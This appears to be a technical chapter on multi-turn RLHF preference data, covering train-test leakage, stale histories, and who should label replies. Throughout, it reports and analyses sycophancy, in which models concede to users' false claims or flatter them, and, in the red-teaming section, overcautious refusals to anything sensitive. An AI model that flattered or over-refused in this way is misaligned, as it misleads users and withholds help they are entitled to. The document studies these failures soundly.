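The four rows of the Berlin Wall conversation share a topic, a labeler and much of their text. Similar overlap caused a problem for OpenAI with InstructGPT's rankings. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. With nine replies to a prompt, each reply belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could use it in eight separate updates. The researchers fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update. The model then had to process each reply only once, and it was much more accurate on held-out data.

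Unrolling a conversation repeats its history across rows, but each pair of candidate replies appears only once, so overfitting should be milder than if the pairs repeated too. A cautious team can train its reward model for a single pass over the data, as Anthropic usually did in 2022. If the loss on held-out data rises before the pass ends, the team can try putting all the rows of a conversation in the same batch.

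Randomly splitting the rows into training and test sets can also leak chosen replies from test rows into the training set. Suppose row 3 of the Berlin Wall conversation goes into the test set and row 4 into the training set. The history of row 4 contains C3, the reply that the labeler chose at turn 3. The reward model has therefore processed C3 during training but never R3, so it can get row 3 right by giving familiar text a higher score. If 90% of rows go into the training set, a test row from turn 1 of this conversation has a 99.9% chance of having at least one later row in the training set.

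Later rows can reveal the answer to any turn except the last one in a conversation. Test accuracy that is clearly higher on earlier turns than on last turns is therefore a warning sign of leakage. A small gap means little, because Anthropic's reward models were slightly more accurate on first turns anyway. The more reliable check is to split the data again by conversation, retrain, and see whether accuracy falls.

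Splitting by conversation removes this leak. All branches of a conversation tree should stay in the same split. If the dataset has no conversation IDs, the code can group rows whose histories begin with the same text. OpenAI similarly removed duplicate prompts by looking for long shared beginnings.

Splitting the data by conversation still leaves the same people in both the training and test sets. OpenAI split its data by user, so nobody's prompts were in both. It also hired a second group of labelers, who had labeled none of the training data, to test whether its models had merely learned the original labelers' preferences. The new labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original group, so labels from new labelers are not necessarily noisier.

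Splitting by annotator is harder when a few people produced most of the data, as in Anthropic's early collection, where 20 people produced 80% of it. The result may then depend heavily on which person the team holds out, so it is better to hold out several people, or each person in turn.

Related rows also make test results look more precise than they are. Suppose a reward model gets 70% right on 1,000 test rows. If the rows were independent, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points. If they come from 100 conversations with ten turns each and $\rho$ is 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the standard error is about 2.4 points. A two-point gain from a new training method could then easily be due to chance. Researchers usually get accurate error bars by resampling whole conversations instead of rows.

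### Histories with too few mistakes

Continuing from the chosen reply keeps many mistakes out of the training histories, but in use nobody picks the better of two replies before the user continues. As a rough estimate, if one reply in five contains a serious mistake and labelers always avoid the mistake when they can, both candidates are bad only 4% of the time. About 12% of the training histories at turn 4 would then contain a serious mistake, compared with 49% in use, where there is only one reply per turn. The actual gap is smaller because real labelers miss mistakes.

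Models are also bad at recovering. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including the older GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, in eight-turn coding conversations. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the code lost some behavior that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming data had the opposite bias, because workers chose the more harmful reply and continued from it. Bai and colleagues report that many models from an earlier stage of the project gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, and some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This result differs from what such data might seem to teach, which is how to recover from bad replies.

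Bai and colleagues think they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can score well on a harmful request by saying it can't answer, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. During training, the model's harmlessness scores reached the extreme upper end of the range in the reward model's red-teaming comparisons, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the normal range.

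A better reply would have explained why the request was harmful and perhaps talked the user out of it, which Bai and colleagues call "hostage negotiation". The data contained few such replies after the first turn. By then the model had usually gone along with the user, and labelers were comparing two more replies that did the same. Their labels showed which reply was worse, but seldom what a good one would have been. A history containing a mistake is therefore useful only if at least one candidate reply handles the mistake well.

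Anthropic partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. The researchers advised having workers choose the better reply instead, but in early versions of the task, workers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harmful replies and also pick the least harmful one, and made labeling errors.

Workers can always mark the better reply while the software continues from the worse one in a small share of turns, perhaps one in ten. Existing data can also provide histories that contain a worse reply. In the Berlin Wall conversation, the user's request for a summary at turn 4 makes sense after either the rejected apology or the chosen reply. A team could put R3 into the history, generate several new summaries, and have someone choose between them. If none returns to 1989, an annotator can write one that does.

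To see whether the dataset needs this, a team can have people check for mistakes in a few hundred earlier replies from the training histories and the same number of replies from the current model. If the model's replies contain mistakes three times as often, the model has been trained on too few histories that contain mistakes.

### Histories from older or other models

Even if a history contains a realistic number of mistakes, they may not be the kind the model being trained would make, because a different model wrote the history. This mismatch between training and use is called *covariate shift*.

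An experiment by Laban and colleagues gives a sense of how strongly a model's earlier replies affect its next one. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the parts of a task as a list in a single message, but 59.1 when it received them one at a time. In a third version, the user also sent the parts one at a time but restated them all in a final message, and the model scored 76.6. Most of the remaining 14-point gap from the single-message score presumably comes from the earlier conversation still in its context.

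Early mistakes seem to cause much of the harm. On math and coding tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because models may also behave differently on harder tasks. Scores also varied much more than in single-turn tests, with a model's best runs on the same task scoring about 50 points higher than its worst.

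Laban's team repeated the tests on newer models in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

Gao and colleagues deal with old histories by replacing them. Their method, REFUEL, works like this:

1. The current policy takes an opening message from the dataset and holds a conversation with a simulated user.
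2. The software picks one turn at random, goes back to it, and has the policy write a second reply to the same history.
3. The policy and the simulated user continue from the second reply until both versions have the same number of turns.
4. A reward model scores each finished conversation.
5. Training adjusts the policy's probabilities for the two replies at the chosen turn, based on the difference between the scores.

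After going through the whole dataset, the software starts again with the updated policy. In the Berlin Wall example, it might go back to turn 3, where one version keeps 1989 and the other apologizes, and compare the two conversations after the summary. The loss for each pair is

$$\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y' \mid x)}\right]-\big(R-R'\big)\right)^2$$

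Here $x$ is the shared history, $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the finished conversations, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated them. (Gao and colleagues write $1/\eta$ where this formula has $\beta$.) With $\beta = 1$ and a score difference of 0.7, the loss is zero when the odds of $y$ relative to $y'$ have doubled. As in DPO, the $Z(x)$ term cancels because the two replies share a history. Unlike DPO, the method uses the size of the score difference as well as its direction.

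A single continuation can go well or badly by luck, but minimizing squared error makes the model predict an average, so the luck evens out over many pairs.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama 3.1 70B as the simulated user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with those of the original 8B model on 500 test conversations. The first four rows below show different setups of REBEL, a single-turn method with the same kind of loss as REFUEL. The last row shows REFUEL after two rounds.

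| Who wrote the histories | Who wrote the compared replies | Which turn training uses | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Dataset | Last | 51.6 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Dataset | Current policy | Last | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Current policy | Current policy | Last | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Dataset | Current policy | Any, judged by the outcome | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
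| Current policy | Current policy | Any, judged by the outcome | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Replacing the histories raises the win rate at turn 5 by more than nine points and lowers it at turn 1 by almost five (second and third rows). Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the gain at turn 5 is unlikely to be due to chance. Judging replies by the outcome of the conversation raises the average by about as much as replacing the histories does, and doing both raises it by nearly the sum of the two gains.

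The 8B model trained with REFUEL also beat Llama 3.1 70B at turns 4 and 5, though the larger model was better on average (61.2 against 56.6). On Anthropic's conversations, the researchers kept the users' original questions instead of simulating a user. Against the original model, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons and the best REBEL setup won 80.2%. In this test, as in NVIDIA's dataset, the user's messages may not fit the new replies.

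A team that relies on human labels has none for the regenerated conversations. Its existing labels can still train a reward model to score them, but the reward model needs fresh labels as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues tested the value of fresh labels with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from Anthropic's initial model, and the other was an even mixture from the initial model and its two successors. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, and the benefit didn't come from having more data because the datasets were about the same size.

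One sign of outdated histories is that the policy assigns a much lower probability per token to the earlier replies in the dataset than to its own replies at the same turn. Another is that the reward model ranks newer replies less accurately. Anthropic's final reward model was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the initial model, but on only 67% of those from the latest models. Some of that drop occurs because the latest models more often produce two good replies, which are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one.

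*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) shows that who wrote the earlier replies matters even when the mask excludes them from the loss. In its method, supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to ask for missing details instead of guessing. The original model then acts as the teacher and receives the whole task in one message, where it does better. The model in training receives the task piece by piece and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on the final answer.

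Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 71.5 on grade-school math problems when the whole task was in one message and 44.7 when it was split across several. Supervised fine-tuning raised the second score to 55.6. Learning from the teacher raised it to 60.0 when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7 when the model wrote them itself during training. In both cases, the loss covered only the final answer. Every fixed reply was a request for the user to wait or give more information, so these replies may have been less varied than another model's real replies would be.

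Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method closed between 75% and 100% of the gap, but it lowered the smallest model's score on single-message tasks by 7.6 points. The test had only about 100 problems and a cooperative simulated user. In a small additional test where the user gave false numbers and corrected them later, the 8B model did about as well as before. The method needs tasks that fit into one message and have a complete answer at the end, and many conversations don't involve such tasks. Still, the comparison between fixed and self-written replies is a good reason to regenerate histories where possible.

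### Labels that come before the outcome

A labeler who chooses a reply at turn 3 doesn't know what will happen at turn 4. Lang and colleagues argue that this can make labels on single turns misleading. Their main example is a choice between answering directly and asking the user for more details. A direct answer usually looks better. But if the model lacks the details it needs to answer well, asking for them may lead to a much better conversation, and the labeler can't tell without seeing how the user responds.

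In the Berlin Wall conversation, for example, both replies at turn 3 might repeat that the Wall fell in 1989, while only one also asks whether the user is thinking of the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. That question is helpful if the user did confuse the two events and a distraction if not.

Lang and colleagues therefore compare finished conversations that start from the same opening. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), still needs a value for each reply along the way, which it defines as

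$$Q(x_t,y_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[P\big(c \succ c'\big)-\beta\sum_{k=t}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_k)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_k)\big)\right]$$

where $c$ is the finished conversation after reply $y_t$, $c'$ is another conversation that the same policy held from the start, and $H$ is the last turn. A reply has a high value if the conversations that follow it tend to win. Training raises the probability of such replies, and the policy then competes against its improved self.

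In theory, ignoring the KL penalty, this process leads to a policy whose conversations are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. The process doesn't rely on Bradley–Terry scores, so it can handle circular preferences.

The researchers tested MTPO on simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, using small T5 models. Gemini Ultra, a large language model, supplied the preferences instead of people. For comparison, the researchers trained other models with ordinary RLHF on pairs of replies at single turns, judged by their effect on the whole conversation. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Gemini Ultra chose the lessons from RLHF on whole-conversation labels 82% of the time, and those from the best version of MTPO at least 93% of the time. With a 770-million-parameter model, the figures were 55% and 72%.

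These differences are large, but they don't show whether the same would hold for human labels. Gemini Ultra judged complete lessons in both training and testing, so the test rewarded what the whole-conversation methods had trained for. One baseline also raises doubts about the explanation. The researchers continued the conversation from both replies and had the judge compare the results, so the judge saw what followed each reply. RLHF on these labels still did no better than on ordinary single-turn labels. Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels become outdated as the policy changes during training, a problem that REFUEL reduces by generating new continuations in each round.

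The case against whole-conversation labels is mostly practical. In the Berlin Wall example, each one takes nearly five times as much reading as a single-turn label, so the same budget buys fewer of them. A whole-conversation label also doesn't identify the faulty turn, so training on it discourages the good replies in the losing conversation along with the bad one. These errors average out with enough conversations, but few teams can afford that many human labels. Finding the faulty turn is itself a research problem, and *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) treats it as necessary for repairing a failed conversation efficiently.

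Comparing two continuations of a shared history is a reasonable compromise, because the conversations are identical up to a known turn. It takes more work than labeling a single reply, so it is best reserved for turns where the outcome is likely to matter. A team could take 200 labeled turns in which one candidate asks the user a question and the other answers directly, continue both versions for two more turns, and have the same labelers choose again. Because people sometimes change their minds anyway, the team should also have labelers repeat their choices on a similar set without the extra turns. If choices change much more often with the extra turns, the single-turn labels for that kind of reply need replacing.

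## Should the person who writes the prompt also choose the reply?

Suppose the labeler is also the user who writes "I remember 1991. Are you sure?" at turn 3, and believes that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991. This user may well choose the apology over the reply that keeps 1989. If so, training on row 3 rewards the model for giving in, and the conversation history in row 4 contains the error.

An independent labeler who knew or looked up the date would probably have chosen the other reply. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta for Llama 2 had the same person write the messages and choose the replies, while NVIDIA had independent labelers judge other people's conversations.

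John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, called this choice "important and understudied" in 2025. He said sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and chooses the reply, especially if that person is a real user (quoted in Lambert, 2025, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*).

Lambert was writing about a GPT-4o update that OpenAI began to withdraw in April 2025, three days after its release. OpenAI withdrew it because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to replies in their own conversations, and OpenAI said afterward that such feedback can favor more agreeable replies. This fits Schulman's remark, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much it mattered who gave the ratings.

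### Why an author might prefer agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make the more precise conjecture that labels from prompt authors will produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than labels from independent labelers. Their argument starts from two reasons a labeler might prefer a reply that endorses a false claim.

A labeler may favor a sycophantic reply for two reasons. One is *self-agreement*, which means favoring the reply that matches your own belief. Someone who writes a false claim in a prompt usually believes it, while an outsider often doesn't. The other is that a labeler may favor whichever reply seems more supportive or saves the user from embarrassment, even without sharing the user's belief. An independent labeler can do that just as easily, so on this account, replacing the prompt writer with an independent labeler weakens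 only self-agreement.

How much it helps depends on how common the false belief is. Say that people who hold the belief choose the agreeing reply with probability $q$, people who don't hold it choose it with probability $p$, and a share $s$ of outsiders hold it. Authors then choose the agreeing reply at rate $q$, and outsiders at rate

$$sq + (1-s)p$$

With $q = 70\%$ and $p = 40\%$, independent labelers choose the agreeing reply 43% of the time if one in ten of them holds the belief, but 55% of the time if half of them do. They are therefore least useful for popular misconceptions. If sympathy for the user raised $p$ to 60%, they would choose the agreeing reply most of the time even if they all knew the facts.

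People enjoy being agreed with, which may also affect which reply a prompt writer chooses. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had participants rate conversations between chatbots and other people. It suggests that outsiders may notice flattery more than the person being flattered, but leaves that comparison to future work. If so, using independent labelers would reduce the bias toward supportive replies.

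People don't always believe what they write in a prompt. A worker who followed Anthropic's suggestion to ask about machine screws in pasta knew that the question was nonsense. If that worker preferred replies that matched their own beliefs, they would choose the one that corrected the question. If a dataset recorded whether the writer believed the claim, a team could separate these cases from sincere mistakes.

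Studies of people rating their own conversations give some reason to worry. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%.

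Participants nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the most agreeable one, and they were less satisfied with it than with any other version. Making the model more agreeable than its default didn't improve its ratings. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Outsiders gave no ratings, so the study can't show whether they would have judged the same conversations differently.

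Naveed and Fain also review earlier studies in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic replies. In one of them, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model made them more confident in their position and less willing to repair the relationship. A participant who labeled these replies would have a stake in being told they were right.

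### What outsiders miss

The practical argument for letting prompt writers choose the reply is that they can't wait for someone else to choose before continuing the conversation. Lambert concludes that multi-turn collection isn't really practical if prompt writers can't label.

People who write the prompt also know what they wanted, while outsiders have to guess from the text and can guess badly. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions writers assigned to their own posts with those readers assigned. Agreement was between 0 (chance) and 0.45 on Cohen's kappa. Judging a model's reply is a different task, but a labeler who misreads the user's mood may also misjudge which reply suits it.

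The most detailed comparison of users' and outsiders' ratings of conversations is in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022). At a Chinese university, 51 people brought their own questions to a chat in which other people played the search assistant. The users rated their satisfaction with each turn and with the whole conversation from 0 to 4. Three outsiders then read a transcript, tried to put themselves in the user's place, and gave the same ratings.

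| Comparison of outsiders with the user | Single turns | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' middle rating is the same as the user's | 38.7% | 33.3% |
| The same, treating the top two grades as one | 68.3% | 61.6% |
| Outsiders put two items in the same order as the user | 74.2% | 71.4% |
| The same, treating the top two grades as one | 80.8% | 75.3% |

The last two rows are closest to preference labeling because they involve comparing two items instead of grading one. Outsiders did fairly well at these comparisons, and better on single turns than on whole conversations. But they ranked different turns or conversations, not two replies to the same message.

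After a discussion in which they reread the transcripts and saw one another's ratings, the outsiders agreed more with each other about single turns (Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two people, rose from −0.13 to 0.37). Their exact agreement with the user rose only from 38.7% to 42.1%. High agreement between independent labelers is therefore weak evidence that they have understood what the user wanted.

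Chu and colleagues also examined 33 conversations in which the two sides' ratings were at least two grades apart. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them, most often because a reply was too short to be useful. Users also complained about slow replies and other things that are easy to overlook in a transcript. So prompt writers aren't always the more generous judges, at least when a person looks things up for them and there is little flattery.

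A newer study, *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), used language models as the assistants and found even less agreement. People chatted with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B for about ten turns and rated how much they liked the conversation. Three outsiders then rated 96 of the 314 conversations. The correlation between the users' ratings and the outsiders' average was 0.14 for conversations about personal experiences and 0.35 for conversations about a factual topic (1 would mean the same ranking). One user, who talked about an upcoming move, gave the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders gave it 3.67 on average.

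Part of this gap is noise, since the outsiders also disagreed with one another. But users seem to have relied on something that outsiders couldn't detect. They tended to like conversations more when they felt the model wrote the way they did (correlations of 0.75 and 0.67), and outsiders' judgments of that similarity were almost unrelated to what the users felt. A team might not want to train on that preference anyway, because a feeling of similarity isn't evidence of a good answer.

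Using more outside raters would reduce the noise. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found a strong halo effect when people rated transcripts on many separate qualities, such as trust and rapport. One overall impression colored most of the ratings. The paper recommends combining several raters and using fewer categories. For preference data, this suggests asking three people one simple question instead of asking one person ten questions.

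### How often authors and experts choose the same reply

Agreement is much higher when people choose between two replies than when they rate satisfaction. Three public websites that collect users' votes tested this by asking experts to vote again on a sample of the comparisons. *Chatbot Arena* did this for text conversations and *VisionArena* (2024) for questions about images. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experts voted again on 470 multi-turn programming sessions, running all the code themselves without seeing the original votes.

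| Website | User and expert agree | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 72% to 83% | 79.4% and 89.8% |
| VisionArena, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| BigCodeArena | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |

An expert agrees with the person who wrote the prompt nearly as often as with another expert. If outsiders routinely misunderstood what prompt writers wanted, the difference between those two rates would be larger, so a team probably loses little by using independent labelers for ordinary requests.

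These figures are much weaker evidence about sycophancy, because an overall average can hide a large difference on the few relevant pairs. Suppose 4% of pairs follow a false claim by the user, and authors and outsiders agree on 40% of those pairs but on 80% of the rest. Overall agreement would still be 78.4%, too close to 80% to reveal the problem.

*Chatbot Arena* attributes most of its gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors in a reply. Some users may have missed an error because they believed the same thing, and others may have read too quickly. The experts also knew more than the users and hadn't written the prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. Testing that would require outsiders who know about as much as the prompt writers.

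### Keeping both labels

A team can have authors keep the conversation moving and still get an independent judgment:

1. The author chooses one of the two replies, and the conversation continues from it.
2. Later, an independent labeler reads the same history and the same two replies, in random order and without the author's choice.
3. The dataset keeps both labels and records who gave each one.

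The history at turn 4 shows which reply the prompt's author chose at turn 3, so a labeler who judges turn 4 first already knows the author's choice when judging turn 3. Judging the turns in order avoids this, but the labeler still learns the author's choice after each turn and may start to follow the author's taste. Giving each turn to a different person is cleaner but costs more.

In the Berlin Wall conversation, the author reads 2,000 tokens to label four turns. One outsider who judges all four in order reads 2,200. Four outsiders who judge one turn each read 4,000 in total, and three outsiders per turn would read 12,000, six times as much as the author. Getting three labels on turn 3 alone takes 3,450 tokens. Most teams should therefore get independent labels for every pushback turn and for a random sample of the others. The sample shows whether authors and outsiders also disagree where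 nobody has disputed anything.

The design also delays some labels. If a team updates its model every week, as Anthropic did, labels that arrive a week late are for replies from an older model. The conversation isn't delayed, and the team can train on the author's labels for ordinary turns while it waits for the others.

Lost context is harder to fix. Before seeing the replies, the author could write a sentence telling the labeler the purpose of the message, such as "I'm checking a date for a school essay". The note should give the goal and not the answer the author hopes for, or the labeler will feel the same pressure to agree. Independent labelers should also be able to look up facts, as NVIDIA's were, because an outsider who guesses that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 will judge the replies no better than the author would.

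When the two labels conflict, averaging them is usually a mistake. If the disagreement is about a fact, a reliable source should settle it. If the replies differ only in tone or length, the person who wrote the prompt can better judge which was more useful. In other cases, the team can leave the row out of training and keep it for analysis.

For row 3, the independent label would mark the reply that keeps 1989 as chosen, but row 4 would still have the apology in its history. Independent labels therefore correct the training targets, but the authors' choices still determine the histories. If authors often choose replies that agree with them, many later turns will follow a reply in which the model conceded.

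### Testing the conjecture

Shapira and colleagues state the conjecture but don't test it, and no published experiment appears to have tested it directly. Lambert lists the question among those that are hard to study because so many other things vary during data collection.

Comparing existing datasets doesn't settle the question either. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how far labelers favored agreeable replies in three datasets and found a much weaker preference in Community Alignment than in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena. They suggest that the result depends partly on who judges the replies and what they are asked to do. But in all three datasets, people judged replies to their own messages, at least for some turns, and the datasets also differ in models, countries and instructions.

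The Community Alignment dataset does allow a closer comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how 3,603 annotators in five countries chose among four replies at each turn. The same person labeled some conversations that opened with their own prompt and others that opened with one the research team supplied, so a researcher could check whether that person favored agreement more often after their own prompts.

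Only the first turn can be used to compare supplied prompts with prompts that annotators wrote, because annotators always wrote the later messages. The supplied prompts also cover different topics and may contain few false claims, so the researcher would have to match prompts by subject and by whether the user was right. Even after matching, a difference might come from the prompts rather than from who wrote them.

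An experiment can avoid that problem by having both groups judge the same kind of pair. Each pair would follow a false claim by the user, with one reply that endorses the claim and one that corrects it. The number of pairs needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of agreeing replies chosen by independent labelers and by authors. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. Detecting a rise from 55% to 60% then takes about 1,530 pairs per group, or 3,060 labels.

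The experiment needs fewer pairs if authors and outsiders label the same ones, as in the two-label design. It would need about 780 pairs if the two groups disagree on a quarter of them, or about 1,250 if they disagree on 40%.

These figures assume independent labels, an assumption that fails if a few people do most of the labeling. If each person in the two-group version labels 30 pairs, and labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, each group needs about 3,750 pairs instead of 1,530. Recruiting many people to label a few pairs each is therefore better.

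Participants have to actually hold the false beliefs. A worker who is told to insist on 1991 knows that the date is wrong and has no belief of their own to defend. The team could instead give participants a short quiz, find questions that they answered wrongly but confidently, and have them discuss those topics with the model. The quiz also avoids the need to wait for false claims, which may be rare in ordinary conversations. If one turn in 50 produced a suitable pair, collecting 1,530 pairs would take 76,500 turns.

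The same quiz could separate the possible causes, if the independent labelers take it too:

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Outsiders who share the false belief and outsiders who don't | Labelers favor their own belief |
| Authors and outsiders who share the false belief | Being the person addressed matters in itself |
| Outsiders who know the facts, on claims from an upset user and from a calm one | Labelers favor the more supportive reply |

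A difference in the labels would confirm only part of the conjecture, which is also about reward models and policies. To test the rest, the team would train one reward model on the prompt writers' labels and another on independent labels for the same pairs, then compare how each scores replies that agree with new false claims and replies that correct them. The team would also have to train a policy with each reward model, because optimization can enlarge a small bias in the scores.

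## How a preference for agreement in the labels becomes sycophancy in the model

A labeler who chooses the apology at turn 3 of the Berlin Wall conversation adds one bad row to the dataset. That does little harm if most labelers choose the reply that keeps 1989 in such turns. But if slightly more than half choose the apology, training can make the model apologize nearly every time. How sycophantic the model becomes depends on both the size of the labelers' preference and how strongly training magnifies it.

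### How much labelers favor agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 data. They drew 15,000 pairs of replies at random from the helpfulness conversations and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the worker's choice from those comparisons:

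$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they tie. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much workers cared about that feature when the other features were equal.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). With everything else equal, more of any one feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Workers also favored truthful replies, a preference that counts against agreeing with a user who is wrong.

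The regression doesn't separate users who are right from users who are wrong. The question put to GPT-4 also covered the user's preferences, so a vegetarian recipe for a vegetarian counts as a match, even though it isn't sycophantic.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta filled this gap in October 2026. They had a language model find the claims in the user's messages, judge whether each claim was valid, and rate each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The *agreement margin* is how often the chosen reply agrees with the user more than the rejected one does, minus how often it agrees less. The last column below excludes ties, where both replies agree equally.

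| Dataset | Chosen reply agrees more | Equal | Chosen reply agrees less | Agreement margin | Agrees more, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

The two studies report similar numbers for HH-RLHF, although their conclusions seem to conflict. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences probably drive part of the sycophancy in AI assistants, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their results weaken the idea that annotators teach models to flatter. In HH-RLHF, when one reply agreed more than the other, workers chose it 59% of the time, compared with at most about 56% in the regression. The regression figure should be a little lower because it controls for other features that tend to accompany agreement, such as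 politeness.

The two results differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions. Sharma and colleagues ranked the features, and since many of them had weak effects, an effect of a few points ranks high. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether labelers reward agreement when the user needs correcting.

### Where the preference is strongest

Much of the preference is reasonable. The table gives the agreement margin for some of the kinds of claim that Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated. A dash means they had too few pairs.

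| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unsupported, about the user themselves | – | – | −7.7% |

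In HH-RLHF, the margin in favor of agreement is several times larger when the user is right about a fact than when the user makes an invalid moral claim. Labelers also disliked replies that wrongly challenged a user. In Chatbot Arena, only the rejected reply did so in 6.3% of pairs, and only the chosen reply did so in 2.2%. A team that treated every preference for agreement as bias would throw out this useful signal too.

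The exception is Chatbot Arena's +23.4% on invalid claims about morals or other people. Its voters clearly favored the more agreeable reply to these claims, unlike Community Alignment's annotators. In one moral example from the study's materials, a user plans to ruin a negligent landlord's ratings by posting reviews from several fake accounts.

The −2.3% margin is less certain than the +23.4% margin. Each published slice has more than 100 pairs. With only 100, the standard error would be around 6 or 7 points, so +23.4% would be well above zero, but −2.3% would be too small to distinguish from it. The problem also appears in Community Alignment, where the margin on invalid factual claims was +10.1% among annotators in the United States. That figure comes from 375 pairs, which represent only about 125 choices, because each choice among four replies produces three pairs.

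Users who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement seem to favor agreement more. On valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin in favor of the agreeing reply was +21.8% for users who seemed closed to criticism and +13.4% for those who invited it. On invalid claims from users who invited criticism, the margin was −3.5%, so these voters slightly favored the reply that challenged them. This pattern fits the conjecture that prompt authors reward agreement with themselves, although no outsiders judged the same pairs.

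Grading errors probably make all these margins look somewhat smaller than they are, because errors move a margin toward zero if they are random. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other language models as graders. Any two graders gave the same verdict on which reply was more agreeable, or whether the two replies tied, in only 54% to 61% of pairs, but every dataset's overall margin stayed positive.

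### Who wrote the messages, and at which turn

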